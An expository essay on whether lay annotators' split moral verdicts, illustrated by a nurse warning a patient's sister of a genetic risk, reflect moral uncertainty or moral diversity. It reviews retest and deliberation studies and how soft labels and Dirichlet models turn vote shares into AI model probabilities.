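# Whether Disagreement Among Lay People Measures Moral Uncertainty or Only Moral Diversity

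## Moral uncertainty, moral diversity and three meanings of 70 percent

Moral uncertainty is a person's doubt about which moral answer is right. Moral diversity is the spread of moral verdicts across a population, however sure each person is. The two are easy to confuse because the same number can describe either. The confusion matters in practice now that researchers train and test AI models on lay people's moral verdicts.

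Suppose a nurse's patient carries a gene variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The patient makes the nurse promise to tell no one. The patient's sister may carry the variant too, and could get screened if she knew. The nurse breaks the promise and warns the sister. Researchers present the case to 100 annotators, people who label examples used to train or test a model. Seventy label the nurse's action "wrong" and 30 label it "not wrong".

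The count is hypothetical, but doctors do face this conflict. In *Case and Commentary* (2009), from the American Medical Association's ethics journal, a patient refuses to tell her sisters about a familial risk, and the commentary attributes her doctor's difficulty to conflicting duties to warn relatives and to keep confidentiality. Professional guidance does not remove the difficulty. The British Society for Genetic Medicine's *What do I need to know about the sharing of genetic information?* explains that UK doctors may sometimes disclose without consent to protect others from death or serious harm, but that nobody has defined how high the risk must be.

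Lay opinion on the question is divided. Heaton and Chico (2015), in *Attitudes towards the sharing of genetic information with at-risk relatives*, asked 955 staff and students at the University of Sheffield whether a relative's interest in knowing should override the tested person's confidentiality. After reweighting the answers to resemble the British population, they estimated that 61 percent would say no if the disease was neither serious nor preventable, and 20 percent if it was both fatal and preventable. The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers from one university. Still, the split clearly depends on how the case is described, so no single figure represents lay opinion on breaking a confidence to warn a relative.

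### A count, a degree of belief and a forecast

The vote share is the fraction of the people asked who give a certain verdict, here 70 of 100. It may differ from the fraction who hold that view, since people sometimes misread a question or click the wrong box. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) therefore models what annotators believe the right label is separately from how reliably they express it.

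A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a claim is true. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the nurse acted wrongly thinks she probably did, but still has considerable doubt. A person can hold that credence without knowing how anyone else would vote.

The forecast is the chance that the next annotator will say "wrong". If that annotator is drawn at random from the same population, the forecast will be close to the vote share. A statistician who began with no view about the population would put it at (70 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.696. But the forecast can change while the vote share stays the same. If we learned that the next annotator is a genetic counsellor, we might lower the forecast to 0.4, even though 70 of the first 100 annotators still said "wrong".

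So all three numbers can equal 0.7 in the nurse's case, but they don't have to. Suppose a pollster in a slaveholding society asks 100 free citizens whether it is wrong to own slaves, and all 100 say no. The vote share for "wrong" is zero and the forecast is about 0.01, but a reader today will have a credence close to 1 that it is wrong. Anyone who thinks those citizens were mistaken accepts that a unanimous public can be mistaken.

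The opposite case comes from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, a book on how to act when unsure about ethics. Alice has £20. She can eat out, or she can pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she must donate. If we put her question to 100 people in the restaurant, 98 might well tell her to enjoy her dinner. Alice could hear that result and remain just as unsure, and she would not obviously be making an error.

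A tally of verdicts cannot show how unsure the voters are. If 100 people each have a credence of 0.7 that the nurse acted wrongly, and each reports the verdict they find likelier, all 100 say "wrong". If instead 70 people are certain that she acted wrongly and 30 are certain that she did not, the share who say "wrong" is 0.7. Average credence is 0.7 in both groups, but only the people in the unanimous group are uncertain.

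Real publics fall somewhere in between. For a fatal, unpreventable disease, Heaton and Chico estimated that 44 percent would refuse to override confidentiality and 46 percent would override it, leaving about 10 percent with no opinion. They concluded that people are "not ambivalent" about sharing genetic information. This slightly overstates the result, because only about a third of the estimated answers fell in the two "strong" categories, and a person who ticks "agree" may still have plenty of doubt. But opinion can evidently split almost evenly without most people being undecided.

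### What a credence of 0.7 would be about

Moral uncertainty excludes uncertainty about the facts of the case. An annotator who hesitates over the nurse because she does not know whether screening would help the sister is uncertain about a fact. Her uncertainty is moral if she knows that screening would help but is unsure how much a promise weighs against a stranger's health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes the same distinction, and reports that some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty has any bearing on what a person ought to do, though they do not deny that people have it.

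A number like 0.7 can express a degree of confidence in a basic moral claim, but the claim is not an event that happens seven times in ten. Sepielli concedes in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* that a reading of probability as frequency seems unable to give such a claim a value between 0 and 1, because the claim is timeless. A person can still be reasonably unsure about something already settled, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, if they have not looked it up. In the nurse's case, the vote share is only the frequency with which people say "wrong", and there is no corresponding frequency with which the act is wrong.

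Sepielli also distinguishes the confidence a person has from the confidence that is reasonable. He argues that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi's heinous acts because the man was very sure of his moral view. If a vote share can stand in for a credence at all, the interesting candidate is the credence a reasonable person would have after hearing the arguments, which is separate from how sure the voters feel.

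Forecasters' standard test for such numbers is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements made with that confidence are correct. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with probability 0.9 and gets 90 of them right. The paper also notes that researchers sometimes read a model's probabilities as the share of annotators who would choose each label. A forecast about the next annotator is easy to test by asking more annotators and counting their answers. Testing a credence that the nurse acted wrongly would require a list of correct moral answers to score against, and no one has a list that all parties accept.

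### What more information could settle

Machine learning researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself and cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give each answer 50 percent in both cases, but only the second question can be settled with available information, such as a dictionary.

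A single probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. If we know nothing about the coin's bias and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, averaging over them gives a probability of 1/2 for heads. The probability is also 1/2 if we know the coin is fair.

With 100 annotators, chance alone could move the vote share about nine percentage points either way; with 10,000, about one point. This part of a forecaster's uncertainty is epistemic, and collecting more votes will remove it. But a forecaster who knows that the population's share is 0.7 still faces 70/30 odds on the next random annotator's verdict, however many more people are asked. For someone predicting votes, this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone asking whether the nurse did wrong is closer to the person puzzling over "kichwa". She can think about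 whether a promise of secrecy still binds when keeping it endangers a third person, or compare the case with others she feels surer of, and her credence may change without any new votes.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on the question being asked and on what information one may consult. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that uncertainty that is aleatoric in one setting may become epistemic in another, for instance when a learner gains access to an extra feature of each example. A forecaster who learns each annotator's profession gains such a feature. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) notes that better annotation guidelines can reduce variation among human responses if the guidelines influence it, though people often class this variation as irreducible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only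 with respect to a stated resource, and warns that a model may be entirely certain of a wrong prediction.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a small construction that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the sources a learner may draw on. A hidden fair coin has already landed, and there are two sources of labeled examples. In the first, every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. In the second, the label shows how the hidden coin landed. The learner must predict a label from the second source, but all its examples come from the first. Even a million of these examples would not reduce its uncertainty, while one example from the second source would remove it completely.

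The construction is not about ethics, but it illustrates the worry about polling. If lay verdicts on the nurse carried no information about whether she did wrong, then asking ten thousand more people would measure the vote share to the nearest percentage point without helping to answer the moral question. Whether verdicts do carry such information is a substantive question that the construction cannot settle. The moral case also differs from the construction because nobody can look up the answer. People have only arguments, which tend to shift a credence without settling it. Sepielli's example is the claim that one ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Many people object by appealing to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm done as a means is harder to justify than harm merely foreseen. If that doctrine turns out to be false, the claim becomes more probable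 but not certain, because pushing the man may be wrong for some other reason.

### Truth and standpoint

Talk of a right answer raises the question of whether there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes moral realism as the view that there are moral truths independent of human practices and thinking. If realism is correct, the 70 people and the 30 who disagree with them cannot both be right about the nurse. Relativism holds that the truth of a moral claim depends on a standpoint, such as the standards of the speaker or the speaker's group, so people with different standards may both speak truly. The vote share is not a credence even under relativism. On most versions, a person can be unsure what her own standards imply about a hard case, and other people's votes may not settle it. On a crude version, an act is wrong for a society just when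 most of its members say so. If 70 people in a random sample of 100 said "wrong", the credence that the act is wrong for that society would then be above 0.999, not 0.7, because most members would almost certainly say the same.

### What people take the split to measure

Some researchers treat the split as a measure of uncertainty. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a language model to attach a confidence score to each label it gives, and reward it for matching the share of annotators who chose that label. Their tasks are detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which tests how well models recognise moral values in texts, equates "inherent human disagreement" with aleatoric uncertainty. The position is appealing because a model that is 99 percent sure of a label over which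 careful readers divide does seem overconfident. For offensiveness, how readers react is arguably most of what there is to know. This is harder to argue for wrongness, as the slaveholders show. The samples can also be small. Lu and colleagues have between three and six annotators per text, and if four out of five choose a label, the share of the population who would choose it could be anywhere from about 30 percent to nearly 100.

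A single step in a study's method can turn a split among people into a claim about the case. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas, merged the answers into one "survey respondent", and classed a dilemma as ambiguous when between 40 and 60 percent chose to break the moral rule. This is a convenient way to compare people with models, but the label "ambiguous" covers both dilemmas that leave everyone torn and dilemmas that divide people into two camps, each certain of its answer. By the same rule, the nurse's 70/30 split would count as a clear verdict for keeping the promise.

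A more cautious position treats the split as evidence that bears on moral uncertainty, without equating the 70 percent with a credence. MacAskill and colleagues take a similar view when they cite widespread disagreement, together with the difficulty of ethics, to explain why moral uncertainty is "not the exception, but the norm". They do not say that a 70/30 split calls for a credence of 0.7, and they largely set aside how far disagreement should change a person's moral beliefs. Someone who holds this position might hear the annotators' verdicts and end up with a credence of 0.55 or 0.95, depending on how reliable she thinks the annotators are and what else she knows.

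Others treat the split only as a fact about people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) records the share of people who call an act acceptable, puts the same dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments, and takes the difference between the two shares. If 30 percent of people accept what the nurse did and the model accepts it in 5 percent of its answers, the gap is 25 points. The calculation requires no correct answer. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. On this position, the 30 percent have a claim to be represented in a model's answers because they are part of the public it serves, an idea close to what machine learning researchers call perspectivism. The position does not treat 0.7 as an estimate of the probability that the nurse did wrong, so criticizing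 it as a poor estimate misses the point.

In practice, a paper can mix these positions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models with people on dilemmas about which patient should receive a transplant. It defends matching the spread of human answers because many users will query the same system, which is an argument about representing a public. But it also describes models as collapsing "uncertainty" when they give one firm answer where people persistently disagree. Yet the paper studies indecision as a separate response, and a person who chose a patient when they could have reported indecision has given little sign of being unsure.

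## Why people split on a moral question, and how the causes can be measured

A 70/30 split over the nurse could arise in at least five ways, and in some of them nobody is unsure about the moral answer.

Some annotators answer carelessly or misread the case. One might wrongly think that the nurse told the patient's employer, or click the wrong button. Such a vote is no evidence of what the annotator believes or how unsure she is. How often this happens depends on the survey. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, recruited 461 people and dropped 67 at the start for failing an attention check. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 12 of the 2,171 people who finished failed more than one of three attention checks.

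Other annotators may fill gaps in the story differently, such as whether the sister would have learned of the risk anyway. Suppose all 100 annotators think a nurse may break a promise only when nothing else will prevent serious harm. If 70 assume that the sister's own doctor would soon have offered her a test, and 30 assume that she would never have found out, they will split 70/30 despite agreeing completely about ethics. Any doubt here is about a fact, and many annotators will assume one version without noticing. Such assumptions probably matter a lot, since answers in Heaton and Chico's survey shifted sharply with how serious and preventable the disease was. Philosophers of disagreement often treat such cases separately, because learning the facts could end the dispute.

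An annotator may also waver. She feels the pull of both the promise and the sister's health, and says "wrong" on Monday and "not wrong" on Thursday. Of the five causes, wavering comes closest to moral uncertainty among the voters, although morally irrelevant factors can also change her answer. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) tested how the framing of a case changes the same person's answers, and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

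Annotators can also split because of moral diversity alone, with no uncertainty. In this case, 70 annotators firmly put the patient's confidentiality first, and 30 just as firmly put the sister's health first.

The last cause is the choice of whom to ask. Suppose 90 percent of patients would answer "wrong" and 50 percent of patients' relatives would. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 70 percent, and a sample with three patients for every relative gives 80 percent, even though opinion within each group is the same. A researcher may be unsure which mix represents the public, but this uncertainty is about the population, and the annotators may not share it.

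### What one round of votes leaves open

Real splits probably have several of these causes at once, and a single count of disagreement cannot separate them. Researchers sometimes interpret such a count anyway. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) studies which human values people see behind an argument, and classes an argument as subjective if at least one of four annotators assigns different values from the rest. Suppose all four agree on whether an argument appeals to personal security, but each clicks the wrong box one time in twenty. Those mistakes alone will make the argument count as subjective about 19 percent of the time.

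A little algebra shows what is missing. Let t_i be the probability that annotator i says "wrong" when someone puts the case to her. A firm annotator has a t_i of 1 or 0, and one who could go either way has a t_i of 0.5. Score each vote 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". The vote of a randomly chosen annotator then has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This variance has two parts:

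0.21 = Var(t_i) + E[t_i(1 − t_i)]

The first part, Var(t_i), measures how much annotators differ from one another. The second, E[t_i(1 − t_i)], measures how much each annotator's own answer varies, averaged over annotators. The two always add up to 0.21 because the second part equals the mean of t_i, which is 0.7, minus the mean of its square, which is Var(t_i) + 0.49. That leaves 0.21 − Var(t_i). So the vote share fixes the total but is consistent with any division of it between the two parts.

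At one extreme is a population of 100 people who all waver, each saying "wrong" with probability 0.7. They do not differ from one another, so the whole variance of 0.21 lies within persons. At the other extreme, 70 people always say "wrong" and 30 never do, so the whole variance lies between persons. If we could poll each population many times, the number saying "wrong" would mostly range from 61 to 79 in the first and would always be 70 in the second. But a researcher who polled once and counted 70 could have polled either population.

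Asking the same people twice separates within-person variance from between-person variance. An annotator can change her verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong" or the reverse. Each sequence has probability t_i(1 − t_i), so the expected rate of changed verdicts is 2E[t_i(1 − t_i)], twice the within-person variance. In the wavering population, 42 percent of people would change their verdict, and in the firm population nobody would. If 10 percent change, the within-person variance is 0.05 and the between-person variance is 0.16, so about three quarters of the total variance comes from differences between people.

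### What can go wrong with asking twice

The calculation assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on her first. If she remembers saying "wrong" last week, she may say it again to be consistent or to save effort. This makes people look firmer and more divided than they are. If half of the wavering population repeat their first answers this way, the rate of changed verdicts drops from 42 percent to 21 percent, and the formula attributes half of the variance to differences between people, even though everyone in that population is the same.

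Researchers can reduce this bias by waiting longer, hiding the repeated case among others or changing its surface details. But during a longer wait, some people will think the case over and settle on a new view. The formula counts their change as wavering, even though they were firm on both occasions.

Careless clicks also add to the within-person part. If everyone in a population held a firm view, 72 percent thought the nurse did wrong, and each person pressed the wrong button one time in twenty, the vote share would be about 0.7 and 9.5 percent of people would change their verdict when asked again. That is almost the 10 percent in the earlier example, though here all the changes come from misclicks rather than hesitation.

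People can also give steady verdicts without being confident in them. Someone who always reports the verdict she finds more likely has a t_i of 1 even if her credence that the nurse acted wrongly is only 0.55. A retest measures how steady people's verdicts are, but measuring their confidence requires a separate question.

### What retests have found

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 2022 study, people judged six dilemmas in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save five. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then answered again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the agents' names between sessions so that fewer people would recognise the stories. On average, 14 percent of the 288 people in the final sample moved from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas. About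 another 11 percent moved onto or off the midpoint. If 14 percent of annotators reversed their verdict on the nurse, the within-person part would be 0.07, a third of the total.

Fifty-four percent of participants reversed their verdict on at least one of the six dilemmas, so the reversals did not come from just a few erratic people. Most of the changes do not look like lasting changes of mind. In a third session with 241 of the participants, those who had already changed their verdict on a dilemma were more likely to change it again. Only about 19 percent of the changed verdicts between the first two sessions came from people who reported having changed their mind after thinking or talking about the dilemmas. We would expect this pattern from people who waver, but the researchers acknowledge that measurement error could also produce it, and they did not measure how confident participants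 were.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about trolley-style cases were about as stable as judgments about the items of two standard moral questionnaires, even though trolley-style cases are designed to be hard.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions far more often. In the larger of two studies, participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. The results cover 52 people.

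One of these pairs came close to the nurse's split. Patient A had waited seven years and would gain five years of life. Patient B had waited three years, would gain ten, was obese and had two elderly dependents. Patient A received 71.9 percent of the choices. On average, people gave their usual answer to this pair 87.9 percent of the time. The formula uses the rate at which people change their verdicts between two occasions, which is higher than the remaining 12.1 percent. For example, someone who gives her usual answer nine times in ten will give different answers on two occasions 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

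A rough conversion from the published mean and its standard deviation of 14.5 points gives a within-person variance of about 0.085, out of a total of 0.20, and a rate of changed verdicts of about 17 percent. So roughly two fifths of the variance in a real split near 70/30 came from people changing their own verdicts, and the rest from differences between people. With 52 participants, these fractions could easily be off by a fair amount.

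Most of this wavering was probably real hesitation. Careless clicking should affect easy pairs as well as hard ones, yet on the three pairs where more than 99 percent of choices agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On the 72/28 pair, people took an average of 12.4 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of a patient, and found that people wavered more when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. A person in that position is plausibly unsure which patient has the stronger claim.

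*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. People departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept using many features but changed how they weighted them between sessions.

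Keswani and colleagues point out that a person who comes to rely on fewer features may be getting tired or may be working out what she really thinks. A designer who wants an AI system to follow people's moral views would presumably want to ignore the effects of fatigue and keep the considered view. Researchers cannot distinguish these two explanations from people's choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues call for data on people's reasons.

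Studies of labelling tasks outside ethics suggest that some splits reflect how people understood the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then repeated part of the work at the end. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, and their agreement with one another was about 0.32. Because they matched their own past labels only slightly better than they matched each other's, their disagreements probably didn't reflect settled positions, although some annotators will have changed labels because they got better at the task.

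In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective various texts were, and at first their scores were nearly unrelated. When two of them scored a subset again, their scores correlated at 0.68. Some of this convergence was probably due to chance, because the subset included texts whose first scores had differed greatly. But the two annotators' new scores also matched each other better than they matched either annotator's first scores. The simplest explanation is that the annotators first used the scale differently and later used it the same way.

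### Asking people how sure they are

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) did ask about confidence. Live audiences of 3,288 and 582 people were given four moral scenarios, including one about abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. Participants rated how acceptable a controversial action was and then how certain they were of that rating, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

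Depending on the scenario, between 34 and 56 percent of participants chose one of the two most extreme ratings, and people with extreme ratings tended to be more confident. This is roughly what we would expect if people firmly held different values. But 29.4 percent of people who rated an action exactly 5 put their certainty at 8 or more, so a middling rating did not always mean doubt. Someone who gives the nurse a 5 may be quite sure that what she did was partly right and partly wrong.

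A researcher who treats every middle rating as uncertainty will overcount uncertainty, and one who treats every firm-sounding verdict as certainty may undercount it. Even when participants report their confidence directly, an 8 on a certainty scale can't be read as a credence of 0.8, because they may be using the scale to express how strongly they feel.

### Supplying facts and letting people talk

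If a split comes from different factual assumptions, supplying the facts should shrink it. Researchers could test this by giving half of the annotators the nurse's case as it stands and the other half a version that states how much screening would help the sister and whether she would have learned of the risk anyway. If the second group still split 70/30, differing assumptions about those two facts would be a poor explanation for the split.

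Published studies often combine information with discussion, which makes the effect of the facts hard to isolate. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes 15 New Zealanders who deliberated over four days about whether to legalise assisted dying. They received detailed information and heard experts argue both sides. By the end they were less uncertain and more divided. Some had moved from unsure or supportive to strongly opposed, and others from unsure or mildly supportive to strongly supportive. The jury was small, and another 15 people might have moved differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an informed public would agree. It is also hard to explain if disagreement and uncertainty are the same thing.

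Discussion can also bring people's moral judgements much closer together. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) analysed 47 groups of four people who considered ten trolley-style dilemmas. Each person rated the action privately, the group discussed it and settled on a shared rating, and then each person rated it privately again. The average within-group variance of the private ratings fell from 5.92 to 3.42, a drop of about 42 percent. The second private ratings also moved toward the rating the group had agreed on.

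This is a large effect, though more than half of the original variance remained. It is also unclear how much of the drop came from good arguments and how much from a wish to agree with people nearby.

Navajas and colleagues had participants discuss each scenario in groups of three for up to two minutes. Afterwards, the group's average rating was more extreme in 41.1 percent of the debates and less extreme in 42.5 percent. These percentages describe only the group average, so they do not show whether members moved closer together. Groups whose members started far apart were less likely to agree on a shared rating. Agreement was more likely when the member with the middle rating was confident and the member who found the action least acceptable was not.

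Convergence may also be short-lived. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports experiments in which people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. Deliberating in groups moved their decisions toward a fair division, and selfish members of mixed groups shifted the most. The effect disappeared once people decided alone again. If annotators behave the same way, a vote taken while they are still in the group would overstate how much they had come to agree.

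Discussion may also make people more confident in their moral judgments, as Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021) found in *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments*. Researchers studying how discussion affects moral uncertainty therefore have to measure confidence before and after it, rather than infer it from the votes.

### Differences between groups and between individuals

Retests show how much of a split comes from differences between people, but they don't explain why those people differ. One approach is to check whether answers vary with region, background or moral outlook. In the example of patients and relatives, where 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other say "wrong", group membership accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.21. The other 0.17 is variance within the groups, so even a 40-point gap between them leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

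Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) built *D3CODE*, an early large dataset for studying such patterns. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive English-language social media comments were. At least three people in every region rated each of the roughly 4,500 comments. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values.

Ratings differed by region, and for some comments the majority label depended on the region. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. In six of the eight regions, people agreed with others in their own region significantly more than with outsiders. In Sub-Saharan Africa, for instance, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with people from elsewhere.

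Both figures are low, however. No region's internal agreement exceeded 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. This is partly because Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments from those that earlier annotators had disagreed about. But two people from the same region still disagreed almost as much as two people from different regions.

Grouping people by their answers to the moral questionnaire produced one group that was more cohesive than any region. But members of another group, who endorsed the questionnaire's moral statements least, agreed with each other less than with outsiders, so people can evidently reject the same values without agreeing on much else.

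Comprehension also varied by region in the dataset. Participants could choose "I do not understand this message", and the average rate of choosing it ranged from 2 percent in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa to 6 percent in North America, Oceania and Western Europe. A survey without that option would push these people to guess and would count their guesses as opinions.

Newer work models each annotator separately. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators. Three to eight annotators labelled each tweet, marking whether it expressed any of five moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, and whether it expressed the virtue or the corresponding vice. Ren and colleagues first trained a standard language model that gave the same prediction for every annotator, then added a component that adjusts the prediction to each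 annotator.

The adjustment raised the average score from 62.6 to 72.8 on a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy that weights rare and common labels equally. Gains were largest for authority and purity, two of the concerns on which annotators agreed least. A simpler version, which used just three numbers per annotator to represent their leaning toward or away from each label, reached 66.8.

Knowing who the annotator was improved the predictions, so at least some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than random slips. Those differences may not be moral, however. Some annotators tended to mark a concern as absent, which might reflect different values or just a stricter idea of when a label applies. Ren and colleagues matched the simpler version's performance by using how often each annotator chose each label. They had no access to the annotators' politics or questionnaire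 answers, so they could not check what caused these habits.

The annotators also had a different task from the 100 people judging the nurse, because they labelled the moral content of a text instead of judging an act. Two annotators might disagree about whether a tweet calling the nurse a traitor to her patient expresses a concern with loyalty or with fairness, even if both think she was right to warn the sister.

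## How a split among annotators becomes a model's probability

To train a classifier on the nurse's case, a researcher has to turn the 100 verdicts into a target. The classifier takes the text of the case and outputs q, its probability for the label "wrong". A loss function compares q with the target, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the training cases.

The simplest training target is the majority verdict. The nurse's case is then labeled "wrong" in the training data, just as it would be if all 100 people had agreed. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to "wrong". This penalty keeps falling until q reaches 1, so the best possible output is complete certainty, and the 30 dissenting votes have no effect on it.

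Soft labels keep the dissenters. The target becomes 0.7 for "wrong" and 0.3 for "not wrong", and the loss becomes

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives 0.3q = 0.7(1 − q), so q = 0.7. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. A researcher who enters the case 100 times, once with each annotator's label, gets the same average loss and the same minimum.

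This formula contains only the votes and the model's output, so its minimum would be at 0.7 whether the nurse acted rightly or wrongly. If the annotators were the free citizens of the slaveholding society, the best output for "wrong" would be 0. A model that learns its task perfectly predicts how annotators vote, and nothing in the procedure refers to moral truth.

Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that training a language model to minimise cross-entropy recovers, in the ideal case, the distribution that produced the training data. That distribution matches the probabilities of events in the world only if the data represent those events faithfully, and usually they don't. One of their examples is that language models tend to describe bananas as green. Anyone can correct that error by looking at bananas, but there is no comparable way to check the model's answer in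 the nurse case.

Many datasets record only one label per case, so there is no split to preserve. A model may still output about 0.7 for the nurse's case if it cannot distinguish that case from many similar ones, 70 percent of which are labeled "wrong". Baan and colleagues note in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that a model trained this way can learn the variation recorded in its dataset, or spread its probability across labels as a by-product of training.

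### What training on the split changes in practice

In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) compared two versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, one trained on majority labels and the other on vote shares. The data were about 35,000 tweets, 16,000 Reddit posts and 9,000 arguments. As in the study by Ren and colleagues, annotators had marked which moral concerns or values each text expressed.

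Training on the shares brought the model's probabilities only slightly closer to them. The average gap fell from 0.134 to 0.122 for the arguments, from 0.113 to 0.103 for the Reddit posts and from 0.119 to 0.117 for the tweets. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25 for the arguments and from 0.29 to 0.41 for the Reddit posts. The model's score for matching the majority label, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.02 on each dataset.

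One likely reason for the small gains is that the majority-trained version averaged the outputs of five separately trained models. Where the five disagreed because of differences between training runs, their average moved away from 0 and 1, even though none of them was trained on split votes. For the tweets, this average came almost as close to the annotators' vote shares as direct training on those shares did. A model's probability can therefore be close to a vote share for reasons that have little to do with the annotators.

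For the Reddit posts, models trained on the shares also remained unsure about texts on which the annotators agreed. Falk and Lapesa also trained Flan-T5, a model that writes out its answers, by repeating each text once per annotator, with that annotator's label. In theory this is equivalent to using soft labels, but for the tweets it widened the average gap from 0.154 to 0.219. The derivation identifies the ideal result of training, but a real model's output can differ noticeably from it.

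Falk and Lapesa recommend collecting new data on how confident people are about each text, and call for more analysis of how individual uncertainty relates to disagreement.

### When the model does not know how people would vote

A model's output of 0.7 might also reflect uncertainty about how people would vote. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) addressed this problem in *SCRUPLES*, an early attempt to predict a community's moral judgments. They pointed out that an output of 0.5 could mean that half of people will choose a label, or that there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will. Their main dataset has 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with about 627,000 judgments from other users.

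They solved this by having the model output a distribution over possible vote shares. With two labels, the model produces two positive numbers, a and b, which define a beta distribution for t, the unknown share of people who would say "wrong". The density at t is proportional to t^(a−1) (1 − t)^(b−1). The mean is m = a/(a + b), and the variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Scaling up a and b by the same factor therefore narrows the distribution without changing the mean. With more than two labels, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta distribution, and the full method is called Dirichlet-multinomial.

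Three forecasts for the nurse's case have the same mean:

| Forecast | Mean share | Standard deviation | Middle 95 percent of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.40 to 0.93 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.79 |

A Beta(0.7, 0.3) distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1. It gives roughly even odds that at least nine in ten people agree, but leaves open which answer they agree on. Beta(70, 30) makes near-unanimity almost impossible. An ordinary classifier would output 0.7 in both cases.

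The model learns a and b from vote counts. If k of N annotators say "wrong", the loss is the negative logarithm of

P(k) = C(N, k) × B(k + a, N − k + b) / B(a, b)

where C(N, k) counts the ways to choose k of the N annotators and B is the beta function. With one vote per case, the probability of "wrong" reduces to a/(a + b). The loss then depends only on the mean, so the votes cannot determine the width. Two votes per case already help. Under Beta(0.7, 0.3), two different annotators agree with probability 0.79, while under Beta(70, 30) they agree with probability 0.58.

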